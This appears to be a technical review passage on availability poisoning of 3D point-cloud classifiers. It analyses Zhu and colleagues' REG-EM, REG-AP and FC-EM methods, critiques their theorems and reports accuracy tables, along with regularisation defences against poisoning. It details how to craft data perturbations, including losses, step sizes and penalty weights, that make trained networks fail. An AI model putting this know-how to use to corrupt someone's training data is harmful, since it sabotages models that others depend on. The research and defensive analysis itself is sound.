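The proof also requires an optimum to exist, so Zhu and colleagues assume that the loss and the distance are continuous and that the set of possible networks is compact, which in practice means that the weights are bounded. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right class. With unbounded weights, it could keep falling towards zero without reaching a minimum.

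Some invented numbers show how the bound works. Suppose the surrogate can reach a loss of 0.02 on clean data and the poisoner can choose between two poisons. The last three columns give the loss plus the penalty.

| Choice | Chamfer | Loss | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 | Total, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0 | 0.020 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Mild poison | 0.0008 | 0.010 | 0.0108 | 0.0140 | 0.0260 |
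| Strong poison | 0.0030 | 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.0160 | 0.0610 |

The total is lowest with the strong poison when $\beta$ is 1, with the mild poison when $\beta$ is 5, and without poison when $\beta$ is 20. The loss gap is 0.019, so the theorem limits the distance to 0.019, 0.0038 and 0.00095 respectively, and the choice with the lowest total is within the limit in each case.

Suppose instead that the surrogate fits the clean data much better, with a loss of 0.0005, and that the two poisons lower it to 0.0003 and 0.0001. Leaving the data alone is then the best choice even when $\beta$ is 1, with a total of 0.0005 against 0.0011 and 0.0031 for the two poisons. When the surrogate already fits the clean data, a poison can lower the loss only slightly, so almost any distance penalty outweighs the reduction.

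On ModelNet40, clouds look severely deformed above a Chamfer distance of about 0.001. With $\beta=1$, the bound falls below that threshold only if the loss gap is below 0.001. If the poisoned loss is practically zero, the average clean loss must then be under 0.001, at which a network typically gives the right class a probability above 99.9%. When a cloud is misclassified, the right class has at most half of the probability, so the loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Therefore, 15 misclassified clouds among the 9,843 in the training set would push the average over 0.001.

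Zhu and colleagues describe the lowest clean loss as nearly zero in practice but do not give its value. If it were 0.02, the bound would allow a Chamfer distance 20 times the visibility threshold, so the theorem would rule out very little.

### When the poison vanishes

The result is sharper for a loss that is exactly zero whenever the network classifies an example correctly. With $f_t$ for the score that the network gives to class $t$, one such loss is

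$$\mathcal{L}=\max\Big(\max_{t\ne y}f_t-f_y,\ 0\Big).$$

A chair that scores 4.1 as a chair and 3.9 as a stool has a loss of 0. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.2. If some network available to the surrogate classifies the whole clean training set correctly, then $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{poisoned}}$ are both zero, so by the bound the average distance must also be zero. This holds for any positive $\beta$.

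Zhu and colleagues conclude in a corollary that $\delta^*=0$, assuming that the distance is a metric. The Chamfer distance is not a metric, and reordering the rows of a cloud gives a nonzero $\delta$ with a Chamfer distance of zero. This error matters little because a permutation-invariant network gives the same answer for the reordered cloud, so the optimal poison is still harmless.

Cross-entropy is never exactly zero, so the corollary does not cover it. A rough calculation shows what to expect instead. Hold the surrogate fixed, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to all the coordinates of one cloud. If the shifts are small, each moved point's nearest neighbour is its own original, so the Chamfer distance is $2\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2/n$. The loss changes by about $g\cdot\delta$. Minimising $g\cdot\delta+2\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2/n$ gives

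$$\delta=-\frac{n}{4\beta}\,g,\qquad D_c=\frac{n\lVert g\rVert_2^2}{8\beta^2}.$$

As the surrogate fits the clean data better, its gradient falls and the poison shrinks, but the poison vanishes only if the gradient reaches zero. Doubling $\beta$ should halve the shifts and cut the Chamfer distance to a quarter.

### The smallest successful attack

AP depends on much stronger perturbations than an ordinary adversarial example needs. The REG-AP theorem shows how a distance penalty can remove that extra strength. The theorem uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the surrogate is wrong and 0 when it is right.

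Suppose that a perturbation with a Chamfer distance of 0.0002 is just enough to make the surrogate classify a chair as a stool, while one with a distance of 0.0027 makes it do so with near certainty. With $\beta=1$, the objective is 0.9998 for the weak perturbation and 0.9973 for the strong one, so the weak one scores higher. Every successful attack has the same loss, so the best one has the smallest distance. If the penalty on even that attack exceeded 1, the poisoner would do better not to attack. The same is true of the targeted version, where success means reaching the chosen wrong class.

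A test-time attacker wants the smallest change that succeeds. Liu, Yu and Su describe attacks that maximise the loss minus $\lambda$ times a distance, which is the same form as REG-AP. In the Chamfer version, they find $\lambda$ by binary search instead of fixing it. A poisoner instead needs the perturbation to contain features of the wrong class that are strong enough for another network to learn, and a cloud that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may contain very few of them.

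The theorem is less convincing for cross-entropy. In the untargeted version, cross-entropy keeps rising after the surrogate's prediction becomes wrong. If the probability of the right class falls from 40% to 0.1%, the loss rises from 0.92 to 6.91, while the stronger perturbation in the example above adds only 0.0025 to the penalty. The optimum would then be a strong attack. Zhu and colleagues argue that the optimisation starts reducing the distance as soon as the attack succeeds. That doesn't follow for untargeted REG-AP, though it is true of the 0–1 loss and roughly true of the targeted version, where cross-entropy approaches zero as the surrogate's probability for the wrong class approaches 100%.

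### Optima and the route to them

Both theorems describe the best possible solution, which the poisoner never computes. REG-EM alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the poison, and stops after 200 epochs (rounds of this procedure). Its result may be far from the best possible one.

In plain EM on images, if a network can fit the clean images almost perfectly, then that network and the unaltered images are already close to a minimum of the EM objective. EM still produces a strong poison because the surrogate trains only briefly between updates of the noise. Without a penalty, the harmless solution, which leaves the images unaltered, has nearly the same objective value as the harmful ones. The penalty favours the harmless solution, but this affects the result only if the updates reach it.

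The poison plausibly degenerates because the surrogate and the poisoner lower the same loss. As the surrogate improves, the gradient of the loss shrinks, but the penalty still pulls moved points back toward their original positions. For a coordinate that has moved by 0.05 in a cloud of 1,024 points, the gradient of the penalty is $4\times0.05/1024\approx0.0002$ when $\beta$ is 1. Once the gradient of the loss on that coordinate falls below 0.0002, the next update moves the point back. An $\ell_\infty$ limit has no such pull. PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient, so without a penalty even a very small gradient moves the point by a full step.

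Zhu and colleagues compare degeneracy to mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, where one network is trained to make images that another classifies as real, and may end up making only a few kinds. The comparison is loose because those two networks have opposite objectives, whereas the problem with REG-EM is that the surrogate and the poisoner have the same objective.

The ideal objective for availability poisoning, which maximises the trained model's loss on clean data, would not have this weakness. Leaving the data unchanged keeps that loss low, and subtracting a Chamfer penalty of a few thousandths would rarely change which poison is best. REG-EM degenerates because it adds the penalty to an approximation that favours easy training data, whether or not those data ruin the model.

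### Varying the strength of the penalty

Zhu and colleagues tested for degeneracy in practice by making REG-EM poisons with different values of $\beta$. Neither the Chamfer distance nor the test accuracy changed much, whereas FC-EM responded clearly to the same test. They take this as a sign that the poison degenerates as soon as the poisoner applies a distance penalty.

That explanation does not fit the REG-EM poisons, which had not vanished and so could still shrink. On ModelNet40 with $\beta=1$, their Chamfer distance was $1.7\times10^{-4}$ with PointNet as the surrogate, $6.5\times10^{-4}$ with DGCNN and $13.2\times10^{-4}$ with PointNet++. Near an optimum, the size of such a poison should change with $\beta$, because the bound is proportional to $1/\beta$ and the rough calculation for cross-entropy gives $1/\beta^2$. A flat curve suggests that the updates had settled away from an optimum.

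The step size is one possible reason. REG-EM used PGD steps of 0.015. If the updates depend only on the sign of the gradient, every step moves a coordinate by the full 0.015 however small the penalty's gradient is, so the points can oscillate around their original positions without settling there. If every coordinate were one step away from its original value, the Chamfer distance would be $2\times3\times0.015^2=13.5\times10^{-4}$ for any $\beta$. This is close to the figure for PointNet++, but the match may be a coincidence, since the Hausdorff distance shows that some points in those clouds moved much further than one step.

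A few stray points seem to account for much of the PointNet poison's size. Its Hausdorff distance was 0.0078, which, if squared like the other reported values, means that the furthest point in a typical cloud had moved by about 0.09. One such point adds about $1.5\times10^{-5}$ to the Chamfer distance, so at most about 11 of the 1,024 points can have moved that far. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) describes a similar pattern in an attack that combined a Chamfer penalty with a cap of 30 cm on the Chamfer distance. Only a few points moved, but they moved far. The cap allowed this because it applied to the average over the whole cloud.

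### Accuracy after training on penalised poisons

The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on clean test data after Zhu and colleagues trained it on penalised poisons with $\beta=1$. The figures in brackets are Chamfer distances in units of $10^{-4}$.

| Data | Network | Clean | REG-EM | REG-AP | Targeted REG-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 90.70 | 86.22 (1.7) | 75.32 (5.5) | 72.61 (5.1) |
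| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 93.06 | 87.52 (13.2) | 88.11 (5.4) | 77.88 (3.0) |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 92.64 | 85.21 (6.5) | 88.49 (7.8) | 75.97 (3.3) |
| ModelNet40 | PCT | 92.02 | 80.96 (4.5) | 72.89 (6.2) | 71.64 (7.8) |
| ModelNet40 | PointMLP | 93.84 | 85.86 (3.4) | 87.56 (7.3) | 69.41 (2.7) |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 74.87 | 69.71 (2.3) | 67.13 (2.0) | 50.60 (3.2) |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet++ | 85.54 | 72.46 (4.0) | 73.49 (4.7) | 52.32 (2.3) |
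| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 81.07 | 65.23 (4.0) | 56.63 (9.5) | 43.72 (5.9) |
| Faces | PointNet | 98.1 | 50.9 (4.5) | 79.3 (2.0) | 91.1 (0.8) |

On ModelNet40, REG-EM lowered accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points for PointNet and 5.5 for PointNet++. Targeted REG-AP did more harm, but much less than targeted AP, which cut accuracy to 45.34% for PointMLP and 56.33% for PointNet++. On OmniObject3D, another object dataset, PointNet's accuracy was 66.4% after REG-EM, compared with 45.4% after plain EM and 72.6% with clean data.

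The penalty does not always weaken the poison. On faces, EM left accuracy at 53.5%, and REG-EM did slightly more damage with less than a fifth of the Chamfer distance. REG-AP was marginally stronger than AP on PointNet++, again at about a fifth of the distance. On the blood vessels of IntrA, targeted REG-AP lowered DGCNN's F1-score to 0.207, close to the 0.179 of targeted AP, with a Chamfer distance of $0.7\times10^{-4}$ instead of $15.1\times10^{-4}$. On the same data, however, targeted REG-AP lowered PointNet++'s score only from a clean 0.821 to 0.747, while targeted AP lowered it to 0.288. Targeted REG-AP also lost nearly all its effect on faces.

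These comparisons don't show how much of the weakness comes from the penalty and how much from the smaller size of the poisons alone. The penalised poisons are mostly much smaller than the ones made under the 0.08 limit, so some loss of strength is expected. Zhu and colleagues report no control run of EM or AP with a tighter $\ell_\infty$ limit that gives the same Chamfer distance as the penalised version.

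Size does not fully explain the difference, though. On PointNet++, the REG-EM poison had a Chamfer distance of $13.2\times10^{-4}$ and left accuracy at 87.52%, while FC-EM reduced accuracy to 31.12% with a distance of $8.9\times10^{-4}$. REG-EM did far less damage even though its poison was about 50% larger and above the threshold for visible deformation. On IntrA with PointNet, the two poisons were almost the same size ($2.1\times10^{-4}$ and $2.0\times10^{-4}$), but the F1-score was 0.471 after REG-EM and 0.285 after FC-EM.

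A poison can thus be large and still contain little that predicts the label. This is likely due in part to the timing of the updates. If the surrogate already classifies a cloud well, shifting its points lowers the loss only slightly, so the updates are unlikely to build a pattern that all the chairs share. The remaining shifts add distance without forming a useful shortcut. FC-EM avoids this by giving the poisoner a different loss from the surrogate's, one that compares features across examples.

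### Penalties on the trainer's weights

In machine learning, regularisation usually means a penalty on the weights of a model, and a trainer can use one to limit the damage from a poison. For a model with weights $w$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}(w)$, the trainer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal{L}(w)+e^{\lambda}\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

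The $L_2$ penalty on the left adds up the squared weights, and the $L_1$ penalty on the right adds up their absolute values. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller. This often makes a model more stable, meaning that changing a few training examples affects its predictions less.

In 2015, Xiao and colleagues found that linear classifiers were very vulnerable to poisoning even with such penalties. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, objected that the earlier study kept $\lambda$ constant however much poison the training set contained. A fair test has to let $\lambda$ change, because a trainer who tunes it would choose a different value once the data were poisoned.

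In their analysis, the trainer has a small set $V$ of trusted clean examples and chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest loss on $V$. The poisoner replaces part of the training set with a set $P$ of bad examples, chosen to make the loss on $V$ as high as possible. With $S_P$ for the resulting training set, the problem is

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{P}\ \mathcal{L}(V;w^*),\qquad w^*\in\arg\min_w\Big[\mathcal{L}(S_P;w)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

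More generally, the poisoner may pursue a different goal on different data. The outer problem then has separate objectives for the trainer and the poisoner, so the whole problem is a multiobjective bi-level optimisation. In either form, the poison affects the weights both directly and by changing the best value of $\lambda$.

This poisoner differs from the ones who use EM and AP. The bad examples make up only a fraction of the training set, but they have wrong labels and can differ from real data by any amount within the valid range of values. The poisoner also knows everything about the trainer, including $V$. Availability poisoning leaves the labels unchanged and usually alters all the data slightly, so conclusions about one kind of attack may not hold for the other.

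The models are small enough for the researchers to differentiate through training, which is impractical for large networks. They train a model for a fixed number of steps, then work backwards through those steps to find how the poisoned examples and $\lambda$ affected the loss on $V$. They adjust $P$ to raise this loss and $\lambda$ to lower it, clip both to their permitted ranges, and repeat.

### How the best penalty changes with the poison

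In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on two classes of points in a plane and added one point with the wrong label. That point could move the boundary between the classes a long way without a penalty, but barely moved it when the penalty was strong ($\lambda\approx3$). They then tried the bad point in many different places and looked for the best penalty strength $\lambda$ for each. The best value was much higher where the point would have done most damage to an unpenalised model.

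One of the 2020 experiments used a small neural network to tell dogs from fish, with 2,048 features per picture taken from a larger image network. The training set had 512 examples and the trusted set had 171. With a very weak penalty ($\lambda=-8$), the test error rose to 12% when 16.6% of the training set was poisoned. With a learned $\lambda$, the error rose moderately and levelled off once the poisoned share reached about 10%. A fixed strong penalty also kept the error stable, but the error was already higher on clean data.

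*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) reports later and larger experiments, which cover both penalties and three pairs of image classes: handwritten zeros and eights, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which the poisoner controlled up to 1,750, or 35%. The trusted sets had 500 or 1,000 examples. The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits.

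Logistic regression was very vulnerable to poisoning both without a penalty and with a $\lambda$ chosen in advance by cross-validation on clean data. A very large fixed $\lambda$ limited the damage but made the model too simple to fit clean data well, especially for aeroplanes and frogs. With a learned $\lambda$, performance on clean data was close to that of the unpenalised model, and the error rose only moderately as the poison increased. The learned $\lambda$ rose with the share of poison and then levelled off. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalties gave similar protection.

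Testing at a fixed strength can therefore mislead in two ways. A strength that suits clean data is too weak for poisoned data, so the method looks more fragile than it would if the trainer retuned the penalty. A very high strength makes the method look robust, but only because the test doesn't measure the accuracy lost on clean data.

Penalties made more difference in neural networks, which a poisoner can distort in more ways than a linear model. When each layer had its own $\lambda$, its learned value rose faster in the later layers than in the first. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues infer that the later layers are more vulnerable, although the difference narrowed when the poison was very strong.

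Much of the benefit depends on the trusted set. Cross-validation on the poisoned training set would not be a substitute, because the examples used to choose $\lambda$ would also contain poison. With a learned $\lambda$, larger trusted sets gave lower test errors on the aeroplanes and frogs but higher errors on the digits and the clothes. The poisoner in these experiments optimises against the same trusted examples, so a larger set also helps to make a poison that works on new data. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because the method finds only local solutions and a better optimiser might produce a more damaging poison.

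None of these experiments used point clouds or graphs. A weight penalty may help less against availability poisoning, where every training example can contain the shortcut, because a network may need only small weights to use a simple pattern. A stronger penalty could favour that pattern over the more complicated shape of the object. A trusted set would still be useful, since a high loss on it would reveal that the training data had misled the model.

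## Making the poison in feature space

In REG-EM, the surrogate and the poisoner lower the same loss. Zhu and colleagues designed Feature Collision Error-Minimisation (FC-EM) to give the poisoner its own loss. The surrogate still trains on cross-entropy. The poisoner shifts the points to change the cloud's features, the vector that the surrogate computes from the cloud and then classifies. PointNet's feature vector consists of the 1,024 numbers left after max pooling. DGCNN's has 2,048 because it uses both max and average pooling.

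The poisoner wants the poisoned chairs to have features that are similar to each other and different from those of stools or tables. A network trained on the released data can then recognise chairs by the shared effect of the shifts, without learning much about their shape.

### The feature collision loss

Write $z_j=g(x_j+\delta_j)$ for the features of the poisoned cloud $j$, where $g$ is the part of the surrogate that computes them. The loss compares feature vectors by cosine similarity,

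$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert_2\lVert v\rVert_2},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For cloud $j$ in a batch $B$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fc}}(j)=-\log\frac{\sum_{k\in B,\;y_k=y_j}\exp\big(s(z_j,z_k)/t\big)}{\sum_{k\in B}\exp\big(s(z_j,z_k)/t\big)} .$$

The numerator sums over only the clouds in $j$'s class, while the denominator sums over the whole batch. The loss is therefore low when the clouds most similar to $j$ share its label. The temperature $t$ sets how sharply the loss responds to small differences in similarity. Zhu and colleagues use $t=0.1$, which multiplies every difference by ten before the exponential. They adapted the loss from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture.

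For example, a batch might contain two chairs, A and B, and one stool, with similarities of 0.8 between the chairs, 0.9 between chair A and the stool, and 0.7 between chair B and the stool. Dividing both sums by $\exp(1/t)$ gives each comparison a weight of $\exp((s-1)/t)$, where $s$ is the similarity. With $t = 0.1$, the weight is 1 for a cloud compared with itself, 0.135 for the two chairs, 0.368 for chair A and the stool, and 0.050 for chair B and the stool.

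| Cloud | Sum over its class | Sum over the batch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair A | 1 + 0.135 = 1.135 | 1.503 | 0.281 |
| Chair B | 1 + 0.135 = 1.135 | 1.185 | 0.043 |
| Stool | 1 | 1.418 | 0.349 |

The average loss is 0.224. If the poisoner shifts the points until the chairs have a similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.2 with the stool, the average loss falls to about 0.0004.

The formula as printed also compares each cloud with itself, which contrastive losses normally avoid. This comparison always has the largest possible weight, so making two chairs more alike lowers the loss by less than it otherwise would, and the loss mainly pushes classes apart. In the batch above, chair A's loss falls about eight times as fast when its similarity to the stool decreases as when its similarity to chair B increases.

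An experiment on batch size is consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues chose batches of 128 clouds, four times the usual size for training on point clouds, so that most clouds would share a batch with others of their own class. If ModelNet40's 40 classes were equally common, a cloud would share a batch of 128 with about three others of its class, but a batch of 32 with fewer than one on average. Yet the smaller batches hardly weakened the poison. PointNet's accuracy was 29.01% with batches of 32 and 27.67% with batches of 128. Very large batches weakened the poison more, with accuracy rising to 36.91% at 512.

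### Why the surrogate leaves this loss high

Cross-entropy can be very low even when the features of different classes are similar. Suppose a chair has the features $(1, 0.5)$ and a stool $(0.5, 1)$, and the final layer multiplies both numbers by 10 to get the scores for the two classes. The chair scores 10 as a chair and 5 as a stool, so the surrogate gives the right class a probability of 99.3% and the cross-entropy is 0.007. The two feature vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the feature collision loss is 0.127 for a batch of only these two clouds. Doubling the final layer's weights would cut the cross-entropy to 0.00005 and leave the feature collision loss at 0.127.

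Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in real training. When they trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy, the feature collision loss did not converge and even increased. The poisoner therefore still has much to gain after the surrogate has learnt to classify the data, which is when the distance penalty in REG-EM starts to pull the points back.

The two losses need not conflict, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as leading in different directions. A poison that separates the classes in feature space also makes the clouds easier to classify. More importantly, lowering the cross-entropy still leaves the poisoner's loss high enough to reduce further.

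### The algorithm

The poisoner starts with unaltered clouds and an untrained surrogate and repeats two stages for 200 epochs. In the first stage, the poisoner trains the surrogate on batches of the current poisoned clouds. The update rule printed in the paper includes both the cross-entropy and the Chamfer penalty, but the penalty has no effect in this stage because the distance between two clouds does not depend on the surrogate's weights.

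In the second stage, the poisoner freezes the surrogate and draws batches of 128 clouds. For each batch, the poisoner computes the feature collision loss and the Chamfer penalty and moves the points to lower

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fc}}(j)+\beta\,D_c(x_j+\delta_j,x_j)\big].$$

The poisoner takes ten such steps of size 0.015 before drawing the next batch. The shifts carry over from one epoch to the next, so the surrogate always trains on the latest version of the poison. After the last epoch, the poisoner releases the shifted clouds with their true labels and discards the surrogate.

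The penalty weight $\beta$ starts at 1. Zhu and colleagues also describe a rule that adjusts it separately for each cloud after every epoch. They intend the rule to prioritize reducing the feature collision loss for clouds where that loss is high, and staying close to the original for the others. The printed rule has the opposite effect. It multiplies $\beta$ by 1.1 for the 20% of clouds with the highest feature collision loss and divides it by 1.1 for the remaining 80%, keeping the result between 0.1 and 10. A larger $\beta$ penalizes distance more, so the clouds with the most feature loss left to remove get the strongest penalty.

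The difference is large in practice, because 25 consecutive adjustments in one direction take $\beta$ from 1 to one of its limits. For most clouds, $\beta$ would drift towards 0.1 under the printed rule and towards 10 under the reverse rule. The main results probably don't depend on this, because they are identical to the results for $\beta=1$ in a test of different penalty weights. That test also includes a weight of 20, which the adaptive rule would not allow. Anyone using the adaptive version can check its direction in the published code.

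### A lower bound on the poison's size

Zhu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that gives a minimum size for the poison, whereas their theorem for REG-EM gave a maximum. Let $\mathcal{L}_2(\theta,\delta)$ be the poisoner's average loss plus the distance penalty. Write $\theta^*$ and $\delta^*$ for the weights and the poison at which the two stages settle, and

$$\Delta=\mathcal{L}_2(\theta^*,0)-\mathcal{L}_2(\theta^*,\delta^*)$$

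for the improvement that the poison brings over clean data. The theorem assumes that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ and that no point moves by more than half the smallest gap between two points in its cloud. It then states that

$$\lVert\delta_i^*\rVert_2\ \ge\ \frac{L-\sqrt{L^2-8\beta\Delta}}{4\beta}.$$

The proof starts with a perturbation of norm $r$, which can lower the loss by at most $Lr$. Since the points move so little, each one's nearest neighbour is its own original, and the penalty in the proof is $2\beta r^2$. The net improvement is therefore at most $Lr-2\beta r^2$. If the average improvement is $\Delta$, at least one cloud must improve by $\Delta$ or more, and the right-hand side of the theorem is the smallest $r$ that allows this.

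With invented values of $L=1$, $\beta=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the bound is 0.138. The proof omits a factor of $1/n$, because the Chamfer distance averages over the $n$ points and the penalty should be $2\beta r^2/n$. For 1,024 points the corrected bound is 0.100, almost exactly $\Delta/L$. The corrected theorem shows little more than that a loss with limited slope cannot fall far unless the points move far enough. A movement of 0.1 spread over a whole cloud gives a Chamfer distance of about $2\times10^{-5}$, a fiftieth of the visibility threshold on ModelNet40.

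The theorem states the bound for every cloud, but the proof establishes it only for at least one. For example, suppose there are two clouds, with $L=\beta=1$ and the proof's own penalty. If the poisoner leaves one cloud unchanged and shifts the other by 0.2, it can improve its objective by $0.2-2\times0.04=0.12$. The average improvement is 0.06, so by the theorem both clouds should have moved by at least 0.07, but one has not moved. The proof also assumes that a cloud's loss depends only on its own shifts. However, the feature collision loss compares clouds with each other, so changing the stools can improve the loss of an unaltered chair.

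The poisons in the experiments moved points further than the limit allows. The limit is half the gap between neighbouring points, which would be about 0.06 if 1,024 points covered a sphere of radius 1 evenly. It is smaller for randomly sampled clouds, which contain much closer pairs. The FC-EM poison made with PointNet had a Hausdorff distance of 0.0135. If this value is squared like the others, the furthest point in a typical cloud lay about 0.12 from the nearest clean point.

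Even without these problems, the theorem would not explain why the new loss works better, because it holds for any loss with limited slope, including cross-entropy, and takes the improvement $\Delta$ as given. The argument for FC-EM therefore depends on the observation that ordinary training leaves the feature collision loss high. REG-EM's results on PointNet++ also show that a large poison is not always effective.

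### Linear separability

A further theorem concerns how easily a linear classifier could sort the poisoned data, since many successful image poisons are linearly separable. The classifier has one row of weights per class, $W_1,\dots,W_C$, each scaled to length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Let $\gamma$ be an upper limit on the cosine similarity between any two rows, and $\alpha$ the lowest average loss that a linear classifier can reach on the clean data, using a loss that is zero for correct answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that some poison makes the data linearly separable at an average Chamfer distance of no more than a constant times

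$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof builds this poison by pushing every cloud in the direction of its own class's row, $\delta=bW_y$. The push raises the score of the right class by $bd$ and the score of any other class by at most $b\gamma d$, so the right class gains at least $bd(1-\gamma)$ over every other class. A cloud misclassified by a margin $m$ needs $b$ just over $m/\big(d(1-\gamma)\big)$. When the rows are very similar, the push raises the wrong scores almost as much as the right one, so it must be larger. If $\gamma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ falls from 4 to about 1.2.

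Zhu and colleagues then measured the average cosine similarity between rows of the final layer in deep networks. It was lower with FC-EM than with EM or REG-EM, so they infer that FC-EM creates more linear separability for the same Chamfer distance.

This inference goes well beyond the theorem. The theorem limits the most similar pair of rows, but the measurement averages over pairs. The theorem's classifier also works directly on coordinates, whereas the measured rows work on features, and the Chamfer distance does not measure how far the features have moved. Finally, the theorem shows only that a suitable poison exists, not that FC-EM finds it. A more direct test would be to fit a simple classifier to the perturbations alone, as Yu and colleagues did for images. Zhu and colleagues do not report such a test, which would be harder to design for point clouds because the order of the points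 is arbitrary.

### Results without a defence

The experiments support FC-EM much more strongly than the theorems do. As in the tests of EM and AP, the poisoner altered the whole training set and used the trainer's architecture for the surrogate. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test data, with Chamfer distances in brackets, in units of $10^{-4}$. Targeted AP is the strongest earlier method in every row.

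| Data | Network | Clean | Targeted AP | FC-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 90.70 | 61.95 (26.7) | 27.67 (8.4) |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 93.06 | 56.33 (22.8) | 31.12 (8.9) |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 92.64 | 57.45 (19.6) | 32.46 (8.1) |
| ModelNet40 | PCT | 92.02 | 67.02 (18.4) | 34.32 (5.5) |
| ModelNet40 | PointMLP | 93.84 | 45.34 (16.7) | 21.88 (6.4) |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 74.87 | 49.74 (13.5) | 33.21 (4.6) |
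| ScanObjectNN | PointNet++ | 85.54 | 34.77 (10.4) | 27.71 (8.7) |
| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 81.07 | 26.68 (13.1) | 23.41 (4.5) |
| Faces | PointNet | 98.1 | 46.9 (7.3) | 11.0 (8.5) |

On ModelNet40, FC-EM lowers accuracy by about 60 percentage points or more on all five networks, at Chamfer distances below the visibility threshold. The two newest networks, PCT and PointMLP, are no more resistant as a group than the other three, since PointMLP has the lowest accuracy of all. On ScanObjectNN, FC-EM's advantage over targeted AP is smaller, and for DGCNN it is only about three points, though FC-EM uses roughly a third of the Chamfer distance there. On OmniObject3D, FC-EM reduces PointNet's accuracy to 20.1%, compared with 40.2% under plain AP, the best earlier method on that dataset.

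On the blood vessels of IntrA, FC-EM lowered PointNet's F1-score from 0.667 to 0.285, PointNet++'s from 0.821 to zero, and DGCNN's from 0.741 to zero. The last two networks classified every clean test segment as healthy. Perhaps they had learnt to recognise an aneurysm only by the poison's pattern, which clean segments lack. Such a complete failure has a drawback for a poisoner, because anyone who tested the model on a few clean scans with known aneurysms would easily notice it.

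The team that designed the method reported these figures, and its tables give one value per setting with no measure of variation between runs. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but most of the gaps on ModelNet40 are far too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The evidence that people would not notice the poison is weaker. Zhu and colleagues describe the clouds as natural and say they preserve facial contours better than an $\ell_\infty$ limit does. But on faces, FC-EM had a larger Chamfer distance than targeted AP and a slightly larger Hausdorff distance (0.0113 against 0.0108). On ModelNet40 with PointNet, its Hausdorff distance of 0.0135 was close to EM's 0.0141, so some points moved nearly as far as in EM's clouds, which Zhu and colleagues consider visibly deformed. They also acknowledge that FC-EM makes points cluster in some places and thin out in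 others. They report no test of whether people can tell poisoned clouds from clean ones.

### Poisoning for an unknown network

A real poisoner seldom knows which network the trainer will use. To test whether FC-EM poisons work across networks, Zhu and colleagues made poisons for ModelNet40 with three surrogates and trained each of the three networks on every poison.

| Trainer's network | PointNet surrogate | PointNet++ surrogate | DGCNN surrogate |
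|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 27.67 | 38.01 | 30.83 |
| PointNet++ | 35.05 | 31.12 | 33.95 |
| DGCNN | 33.31 | 37.88 | 32.50 |

Using a surrogate that differs from the victim's network weakens the attack by at most about ten percentage points. This is a good sign for the method, because PointNet processes points quite differently from the other two networks. Zhu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the defect lies in the data and does not depend on the weaknesses of one network. Poison made with PointNet++ transfers worst, although it works well on PointNet++ itself.

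The test covers only these three networks, and Zhu and colleagues do not report a test in which the trainer starts from pretrained weights. For images, loading and freezing pretrained early layers undid much of the effect of several poisons. Whether it would do the same to FC-EM is still an open question, and it matters to an owner who wants lasting protection.

### Varying the penalty

Unlike REG-EM, FC-EM responds clearly to the penalty weight. The table shows results for PointNet on ModelNet40, with Chamfer distances in units of $10^{-4}$ and Hausdorff distances in units of $10^{-3}$.

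| β | Accuracy (%) | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.12 | 37.8 | 75.7 |
| 0.6 | 28.65 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 27.67 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 | 28.32 | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 41.45 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 56.52 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 59.28 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Li and colleagues describe the trade-off between damage and visibility as a general difficulty for unlearnable data, and here the poisoner controls it with a single parameter, $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, accuracy falls to 19.73%, but the Hausdorff distance rises to 0.12, so the furthest point in a typical cloud moves by about a third of the object's radius. As $\beta$ increases from 0.6 to 1.5, accuracy hardly changes while the Chamfer distance drops by about 40%. A poisoner has little reason to set $\beta$ below 1 on this dataset, because the additional damage is small until the clouds are badly deformed.

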